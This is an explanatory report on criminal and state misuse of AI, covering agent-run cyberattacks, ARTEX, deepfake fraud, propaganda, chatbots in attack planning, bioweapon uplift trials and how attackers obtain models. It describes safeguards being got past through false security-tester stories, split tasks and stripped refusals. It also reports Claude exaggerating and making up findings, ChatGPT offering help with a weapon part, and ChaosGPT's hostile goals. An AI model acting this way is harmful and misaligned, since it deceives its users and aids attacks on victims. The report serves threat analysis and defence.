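In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly 30 targets. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

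The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. They posed as employees of security companies carrying out legitimate tests. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tried stolen login details on other machines. People had to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of data to take.

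Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Two examples in its report give a sense of how the time was divided:

| Stage | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, exploiting it and surveying the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and taking data from it | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The human share of the time is

human time ÷ (human time + Claude's time)

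This works out at about 1% to 14% for each stage. But the decisions people made in those few minutes mattered more than the percentages suggest, because a person could have stopped the attack by withholding approval. Anthropic's evidence that people were not typing each command is fairly strong, since Claude handled several operations per second at peak. However, the company published no technical traces of the attack that outsiders could check, and some security researchers were sceptical.

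Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

But mistakes do not always stop an attack. On 28 November 2025, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker who had found working login details in publicly accessible online storage. The attacker then gained administrator control of the victim's cloud account in about eight minutes, according to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026). Sysdig believes a language model wrote the attacker's code, partly because it referred to account numbers and a GitHub repository that did not exist. These mistakes did not stop the attack because they were not in the parts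 that mattered most.

### A flaw that an AI helped to find

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it on many victims. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that asks for something like a code from a phone.

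The exploit worked only if the attacker already had a valid username and password. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the planned attack. This case is evidence of preparation for a crime, not of a successful break-in.

Judging from the code's style and contents, Google had high confidence that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. The type of flaw also fits with a model having helped. The programmer had written a rule that wrongly trusted certain requests, but nothing in the program crashed or looked broken. Conventional scanners are good at finding crashes and unsafe handling of data, while a language model can compare what a programmer seems to have intended with what the code allows.

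Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attack on real victims that used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who was targeting European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for the flaw. The exploit created an administrator account on at least four victims' sites without valid login details. Separately, the activist's agents took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. It is less clear whether Claude or the activist first spotted the WordPress flaw.

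The same report covers GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that continuously searched for new flaws. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group's AI agents studied the software in network equipment, suggested possible weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory. In one month, this produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. AI-written bug reports and exploits often turn out to be wrong, but the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several new flaws in a major security product. The group targeted about 50 organisations and stole student records from an education company.

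### Thousands of logins in under six hours

One of the fastest large-scale cases took place in the second quarter of 2026, according to CyberInsider, though Google did not report it until September. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced it to an attacker who was probably after money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up a group of AI agents that stole thousands of login details in less than six hours.

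The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents. Planning, building and running the operation took six hours (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The agents scanned for victims, fixed problems and switched between internet addresses with little human input.

Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, the attacker would have collected a login every 11 seconds on average. But the figure does not cover the first break-in, which Google did not attribute to the agents. The case is therefore strong evidence that agents can build and run a mass theft quickly once somebody has given them a place to start.

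John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to choose "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", ITPro reported.

### The same methods in more hands

GTG-1002's methods had spread well beyond that group by 2026. Anthropic found that AI directly carried out or coordinated the attacks in most of the operations in its September report. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The report covers the company's most notable cases, so they are not typical of criminal AI use. None involved its strongest models at the time, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

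In one case, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let an attacker into an account without a password. The tokens came from over 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

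A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly connected with Ukraine, European governments and military drones. The agents tested the malware against security products and, if any recognised it, rewrote it and tested it again until none did. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. The group could therefore replace a detected program without waiting for a programmer, although it still had to get the new version onto a victim's computer.

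Some companies' threat reports cover misuse other than break-ins. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda.

### Ransomware in British schools

In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender described an attack that involved an unusual mixture of human and apparent AI work. An affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM, meaning someone who carries out attacks with the group's software, broke into a UK school's network and then linked separate networks to reach other schools.

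The best evidence is the timing of the attacker's commands, which Baciu analyses in detail in *3AM Hits European Schools*. On 13 September a command failed to produce what the attacker wanted. The attacker ran it again after 41 seconds, changed it slightly 49 seconds later, and switched to a completely different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to run it again.

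The same pattern held across nine retries, each of which took between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much had changed. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which would fit a person reading the results and deciding what to do next. Bitdefender's explanation is that a person chose the tasks and a language model rewrote commands that failed.

The attacker also made a mistake typical of a language model, trying to contact the schools' backup software using connection details that did not match the software's manual. But Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer, so he could not identify the model or tell whether an agent was sending the commands itself or somebody was copying them back and forth from a chatbot.

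Baciu found little else that was new. Apart from the file-encrypting program, the attacker mainly used tools built into Windows and a few well-known hacking tools. The model would have been most useful for the repetitive work of connecting the schools' networks, where one wrong setting stops the work. Those new connections were easy for a defender to spot because schools rarely create them.

### One operator and more than ten models

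In an investigation it called BOSSAI, the security company Acronis found that one operator had connected more than ten AI models to tools for surveying networks, scanning for weaknesses and exploiting them. The operator gave the agents tasks and followed their progress through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security. Saved instructions carried methods and information about targets from one operation to the next.

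The activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand, and included collecting telephone data in Mexico. This is a wide reach for one person, but it does not show how many of the attacks succeeded.

BOSSAI's operator had also given up some of the control that the people behind GTG-1002 kept. The agents could choose and run several tools without approval, within their permissions. The operator could still assign new work and watch the agents, but might not learn about a particular attack until after it happened.

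### ARTEX

GTG-1002's attackers had to build software to coordinate their agents, but later attackers could download such software. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX's agents can use language models from several companies, but the tool does not contain a model itself.

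Criminals and suspected state groups began using ARTEX almost immediately. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other industries. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also warned that people with little technical skill could now run complex attacks on several organisations at once.

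The most detailed cases come from South Korea and from users of ConnectWise, a company that provides online backups:

- **South Korean banks.** A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code agents and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.
- **A South Korean gang.** Police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
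- **ConnectWise customers.** Microsoft attributed these attacks to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers in the ConnectWise case, about 7% of the 2,250 targeted. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the larger figure counts customers with attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Several news reports made the case sound larger than it was, including one in Infosecurity Magazine, which wrote that the attack enabled access to all 2,250 customers' systems.

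Accounts of another ARTEX user, the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda, differ even more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica gives at least nine confirmed breaches among more than 200 targets. Both attribute their figures to the security company CrowdStrike. The lower figure is safer to use because iAfrica distinguishes attempts from successes.

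Amazon learned how people were directing the agents when some ARTEX agents sent requests containing their notes to its decoy systems, which look like real services but exist to attract attackers. The operators had told the agents which countries to attack first, to favour companies over personal projects and to leave targets in mainland China alone. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the agents used stolen access to AI models to pay for further thefts. Amazon warned that targets named in the notes had not necessarily been breached.

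Some attackers used the agents after they had broken in. The security company Arctic Wolf investigated attacks with AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX. In some of them, the attackers broke into web servers by a method Arctic Wolf could not determine, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. They then used AntiFox to search for passwords and other secrets.

ARTEX's developer denied involvement in the attacks and removed the program from GitHub on 8 October. By then other people had copied and altered it, and a paid version was available. In early November, researchers could still find more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, but the developer could no longer stop attackers or testers from using the program. A company that releases an open-weight model loses control of it in the same way.

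### From a patch to an attack

In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using language models to find and exploit flaws without a person involved in those stages. Its investigators found an exposed server containing a group of agents called exploit_agent, which used several AI models, some from leading AI companies and others running locally.

When a software maker announces a patch, the agents compare the program's code before and after the repair, work out which flaw the patch fixes, write an exploit and launch it against websites. Help Net Security describes the targets as popular web applications. Because the vulnerabilities are known, the danger is to people who have not yet installed the patch. They may previously have had some time to install it while attackers studied it, but exploit_agent automates that work.

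The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and the stolen data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is less clear how many of the thefts exploit_agent carried out, because the server also contained scripts for guessing passwords and planting back doors. The operator had labelled the project a "pilot", which suggests it was an early attempt.

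AI-written exploits often fail. After PHP, a programming language used by many websites, received two patches on 21 October, people published hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work. Help Net Security reports that security researchers had to check all of them. Failed exploits matter less to an automated attacker than to a person, because its agents can test an exploit immediately and try another if it fails.

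### What people still did

The table shows who did each job in the main cases. "Unclear" means that the available evidence does not settle the question.

| Case | Who chose the targets? | Who found the way in? | Who ran the attack? | Who made the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | A person, with Claude helping to survey networks | Unclear; attacks began through compromised VPNs | Claude, under close human direction | Claude set amounts and wrote notes for the criminal |
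| GTG-1002 | People | Claude | Claude, with people approving the main steps | No demand; espionage |
| AI-developed zero-day | Criminals planned a mass attack | AI helped, in Google's judgement | Google may have prevented it | No demand reported |
| Six-hour theft | Agents scanned for victims under a person's instructions | Unclear for the first break-in | Agents, with little human input | No demand reported |
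| 3AM | Probably a person | Unclear | A person, with a model probably rewriting failed commands | Unclear |
| BOSSAI | One operator | Agents using scanning tools | Agents, sometimes without approval | No demand reported |
| ARTEX | People set targets or priorities | Agents in many cases, people or unclear in others | Mostly agents | Varied by attacker |
| exploit_agent | Unclear; probably its operator | Agents studying patches | Agents | No demand reported |

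Human attackers kept control of choosing targets longer than any other part of a break-in. This is partly because they have reasons to want particular victims, such as a government with secrets to steal or a company that can pay a ransom. Naming those victims takes little time, so automating that choice saves less than automating the hours of work that follow.

### Faster attacks and new abilities

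Most of these attackers used AI to do familiar things faster or to more victims. GTG-1002 mainly used free, existing security tools. Anthropic later found that it stood out for the software that linked the stages of the attack. Google found that attackers were still getting in through stolen login details and unpatched systems.

Speed can nevertheless decide whether an attack succeeds. The attacker finishes before defenders can intervene if

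attack time < time to detect it + time to respond

Suppose a company notices a break-in after one hour and needs four more hours to lock the attacker out. It can stop an attack that takes a day, but not one that takes three hours, even if both use the same methods.

Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that a probable AI agent attacked one of Amazon's decoys, taking 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. It tried the login details it found in less than ten seconds. No real organisation suffered a breach, and Amazon had only moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent.

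Scale changes the calculation in another way:

expected number of breaches = number of targets × chance of success

Vapor Panda had nine confirmed breaches among about 200 targets, a success rate of about 4.5%. A human team that could attack only ten targets would need a success rate of 90% to break into as many. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that automation would make it worthwhile to attack more victims, and ARTEX allows attackers to do so.

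The strongest evidence that AI provides a new ability comes from finding flaws. Skilled researchers could already find logic errors like the one in Google's zero-day case without AI. But AI let two undergraduates and their colleagues keep a search for zero-days running while they were away, which gives a group with few experts a new ability as well as a faster way of working.

Help Net Security quotes Google's finding that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. The FBI found that ARTEX was noisy too. But an alarm is useful only if somebody can respond before the data is gone, and a three-hour attack at night may finish before anybody reads it.

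Google expects these tools to make less noise as the models and the software around them improve. GTG-20006's agents were already rewriting its malware until security products no longer recognised it. This hid the files, but not necessarily everything the attackers did on a network.

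## What else has AI been deliberately misused for?

Apart from computer break-ins, fraud is the misuse of AI with the clearest record of harm. People have also used AI to get jobs under false names, spread propaganda and prepare violence, though it is often harder to tell how much difference the AI made.

### Cloned voices and faces

A *deepfake* is a realistic fake recording or image produced with AI. One of the largest known losses to a deepfake happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, before checking with head office.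 The fraudsters did not need to break into Arup's computers, and Hong Kong police believed that they had worked from existing videos and added fake voices.

The FBI's internet crime centre counted losses involving AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. The table compares the figures from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* and PPC Land.

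| | Complaints that mention AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion |
| Average loss | About $40,000 | About $21,000 |

AI therefore featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss was about twice as high in AI cases, but this may reflect the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. Investment fraud, in which people may hand over their life savings, made up $632 million of the AI total. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, those aged 60 and over lost $352 million of it.

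The FBI's count depends on what victims write in their reports, so it leaves out cases where the victim never realised that a voice was cloned, and it may include ordinary scams that victims blamed on AI. The true total is probably higher, because good deepfakes are hard to recognise and many victims never report the fraud.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes how criminals use AI for fraud in its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026). Language models write scripts for fraudulent call centres and help callers pose as bank staff or police officers. Voice chatbots make the first calls and pass on the people who seem most likely to pay. If only one person in a hundred is willing to keep talking, the chatbot saves the human fraudster 99 calls. Europol considered agents that could plan and run a fraud by themselves to be still in development. The report's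 fraud chapter gives no figure for losses from AI.

Criminals also use AI for extortion and sexual abuse. An earlier Europol assessment, covered by Fortune (2025), found that AI had significantly increased the amount of child sexual abuse material online. Fake images make it harder for police to work out which pictures show a real child who needs help.

### North Korean job applicants

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, and their wages help fund the North Korean government. Help Net Security reports that Google has found the workers use language models to write their CVs and sound authentic in interviews.

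A fake worker also needs a stolen identity and an accomplice in the right country to receive the company's laptop. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, from Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for keeping dozens of such laptops at home. She had helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme, most of which would have worked without AI, brought in over $17 million.

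AI played a clearer part at KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise online fraud. In 2024 the company hired a software engineer after four video interviews, then noticed malware on the new employee's laptop. The applicant had stolen an American's identity and submitted a stock photo altered with AI.

Anthropic's August 2025 report suggests that AI can help people do a job as well as apply for one. It described North Korean workers who kept their jobs even though they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. In the past, the government would have had to train such people for years. If Anthropic is right, AI has greatly increased the number of people North Korea can send into this work.

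### Influence campaigns

An influence campaign spreads political messages while hiding who is behind them. In August 2026, Google investigated a platform that automated whole campaigns about regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. Its operators asked language models to imitate local slang and include typing mistakes so that the posts would seem human. They also made AI-generated pictures grainy and unevenly lit, like phone photos.

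A separate contractor was building a system to run more than 100,000 accounts. Help Net Security says that each new account would spend some time scrolling and browsing like an ordinary person before posting propaganda. The contractor planned to sell the system to its own government and to foreign customers. The 100,000 figure is the system's planned capacity, and it does not measure how many accounts were active or whether anyone believed them.

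In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political material, including satire and printed posters, but that it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" as a result. It did find a suspected use of voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that added fake narration to a real journalist's video. By November, Google had high confidence that influence campaigns were routinely using language models, though this does not show that the campaigns were succeeding.

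AI-written propaganda can persuade people who read it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested this in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), a survey experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% of people who hadn't read an article about a propaganda claim agreed with it, compared with about 44% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early language model, and 47% of those who read the original propaganda.

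But the researchers showed people the articles and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. A real campaign has to attract readers first, and its effect has to last. If 100,000 fake accounts mostly reply to one another, they can publish millions of posts and persuade almost nobody. Counting posts is much easier than measuring changes in opinion, so reports tend to focus on output and contain very little about whether anyone was persuaded.

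### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Las Vegas police found that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). Three months later, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The suspect had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there, according to court records reported in WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

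Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported that the evidence in the Florida case includes more than 200 AI messages and that the suspect's trial was due to start on 19 October 2026. A victim's widow is suing OpenAI, and PBS says her lawsuit alleges that the suspect asked when the student union was busiest. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT provided only publicly available information, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*.

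In February 2026, a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had discussed firearms with ChatGPT repeatedly over about eight months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). OpenAI closed one of her accounts in June 2025 but did not tell the police, although some employees wanted it to. She had a second account, which the company says it found only after the attack.

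Chat records can show the questions and answers, but not whether the attack would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's defence has some force when a search engine could answer the question. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where ChatGPT responded to a problem with a part the attacker had made by offering to work out a solution for her, which is more like the help of a patient adviser than the information on a web page.

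Organised groups have used chatbots too. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, had used at least five AI tools, including for work on explosive devices. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August over a suspected plan to attack a school and alleged that he had used AI. Few details of the case are public, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

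To test whether chatbots would refuse, US federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. This is good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the plans were, because nobody tried to carry them out.

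### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Biosecurity experts and some ordinary users have obtained alarming answers from chatbots. Specialists who reviewed ChatGPT conversations about biological weapons for The Wall Street Journal judged some of the answers accurate and easy to follow. OpenAI had suspended the accounts but had not told American police, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

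Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who was not reassured, as saying that a chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Someone without training may not know what to search for, so a chatbot can help them even if every fact in its answer is already online.

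Researchers call this added ability *uplift*. They measure it by giving one group AI and the internet, and another group only the internet:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the internet alone

A result of 1 means AI made no difference. A chatbot that only repeated what people could easily find themselves would score about 1, even if its answers looked frightening.

AI helps novices a great deal on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

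Many novices using AI would apparently have scored higher by copying the model's answers. On a test of practical virology knowledge, experts without AI averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The results are very different in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). This gives

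uplift = 5.2 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 0.79

The group with AI did slightly worse, but nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could still more than double a novice's chances. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4, again with a wide margin of error. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

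One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But part of the problem was bad advice. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the trial. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials before the hands-on stage. The new analysis found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

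Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials could show more uplift. That seems likely, although nobody has yet repeated the full trial with newer models. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence that a novice with a current model would fail.

In the newest study, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a small group of novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the new model Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They did no laboratory work. Those using Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had AI, so the study compares the risk of the two models and does not measure how much either one helps beyond internet access alone.

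There is far less evidence about chemical weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human studies published since 2023. The studies cover biology or several types of weapon together, and none deals with chemical weapons alone. The biology results may not apply to chemistry, which involves different materials and skills.

### ChaosGPT

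In April 2023 an anonymous developer created ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose goals included destroying humanity and gaining power over the world. The developer built it with Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models work towards a goal in repeated steps. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons and made notes about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It also posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused to help. Twitter later suspended ChaosGPT's account.

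ChaosGPT may well have been a stunt. It could read about nuclear bombs but had no means of getting one, and its models were bad at long tasks. Its hostile instructions therefore did no known damage beyond some unpleasant posts.

Agents have since become far more capable. By 2026 Palisade's agent could spread from server to server after a single instruction, and criminals were using other agents to steal data from real organisations. Many models would refuse the instructions that ChaosGPT was given, but somebody could give the same instructions to an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

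Such an agent could do serious damage to computer systems. Killing large numbers of people would usually also require materials, equipment and people to handle them, which an agent cannot get just by breaking into a server. An agent with ChaosGPT's goals would now be much more dangerous online than the original, but still far from able to achieve those goals.

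## Where do attackers get capable AI, and can its makers keep it from them?

Attackers get capable AI in four main ways. They disguise malicious requests to a commercial model as legitimate, use stolen or fraudulent accounts, buy access from an underground service, or run an open-weight model without its safeguards. AI companies can make the first three slower and more expensive, but they have not stopped any of them. Once a company releases an open-weight model, it has almost no control over who uses the model.

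| Route | Main control | Why attackers still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a commercial model | Refusals, and filters on requests and answers | Security testers ask for many of the same things |
| Stolen or fraudulent accounts | Account bans, cancelled keys and identity checks | Attackers replace the accounts they lose |
| Underground services | Cutting off the accounts behind the service | Sellers find new accounts |
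| Open-weight models | Testing and delay before release | Nobody can recall the files afterwards |

### Deceiving a commercial model

Some attackers use a commercial model and lie about why they need help. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Chinese hacking group APT31 had posed as a security researcher trying out a tool, then asked Gemini to help plan tests against specific American targets. Another group, UNC2814, used a similar story to look for flaws in the software that runs routers.

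These stories work because they could be true. A router company's own engineers might ask the same questions, and the model cannot verify who is typing. Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did with Claude.

Besides training models to refuse, AI companies use *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Both safeguards partly worked against UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week. Its activity set off the safety systems, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Gemini did not comply with its attempts to create forbidden tools. But the group also used Gemini for research and to fix its code, and those requests look much like any programmer's.

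OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are a rare measure of how well refusals work. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

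An attacker can try again, however. If every attempt has the same chance and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.915ⁿ

This gives a 51% chance of success after eight attempts, but only 23% if the company closes the account after three. Refusals are therefore much more useful when somebody is also watching for repeated attempts, although the attacker may have another account ready.

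### Stolen and fraudulent accounts

An attacker who uses someone else's account doesn't pay for it, and the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Security companies call this *LLMjacking*, after the abbreviation for large language model.

The thieves usually start with an exposed API key or a stolen login for a company's cloud systems. Mandiant handled several cases in 2026, in industries ranging from finance to transport. In some, the victim wasn't using the AI service and the thieves switched it on, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

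Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's finding that victims' charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. In one case described by Help Net Security, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

Other attackers open their own accounts under false pretences. Google Threat Intelligence Group found China-linked groups using software to register accounts automatically, and pooling accounts from several AI companies. Each company may then see only a small part of an attacker's activity. Google recommends looking for signs that supposedly separate customers are connecting through the same pooling service.

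When a company detects a hijacked account, it can cancel the key, as Google did when it cut off PROMPTFLUX. Some providers also log the user out and remove the stored payment card to limit the damage, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*. But LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that some sellers of stolen access promise a free replacement if the provider bans an account.

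Bans can still do some good, because somebody has to pay for the replacements. If a stolen account costs the seller c dollars and lasts d days before a ban, the cost of supplying one customer for a month is

monthly cost = 30 × c/d

Suppose the seller pays $10 per account and charges customers $60 a month. If each account lasts ten days, supplying a customer costs $30 a month and the seller profits. If the provider finds the accounts after three days, the cost rises to $100 and the seller loses money. Faster detection can therefore put a seller out of business even if it doesn't stop the thefts.

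Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. The increase might mean that bans have made working accounts scarcer, but growing demand would also raise the price.

### Underground services

Many criminals buy stolen account access instead of stealing it themselves. Google found that one group typically breaks into companies while another runs a service, which Google calls an LLM Mixer, that collects stolen access and resells it.

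Help Net Security reports that resold access costs $0.10 to $25 per million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use. A long automated attack might use 100 million tokens, which would cost $10 to $2,500. The range is wide partly because the services sell different models, including some whose safeguards no longer work. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

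One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, so Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. The theft of 500,000 requests, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, supplied this service.

Jet Night has announced several outages. Help Net Security says they probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. An outage would have cut off any customer in the middle of an attack.

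Xanthorox had a similar weakness. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, whose safeguards the operators had bypassed. Its sellers had advertised it as an independent, private AI system that could write malware and ransomware by itself, but customers' requests were going through companies likely to investigate them. Google shut down all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

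This is good evidence that some "criminal AI" is largely marketing. Google found that criminals were struggling to build their own models and relied on established ones instead. As long as a criminal service depends on an established model, the company that makes the model can interrupt the service, even if it cannot find the people running it.

### Running a model without its maker

An open-weight model removes that dependence, because it needs no account that its maker could close. Its safeguards are weak protection. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is often easy to undo for anyone who has its files, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an assessment by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An attacker may not even need to undo it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of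 the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help agents develop exploits.

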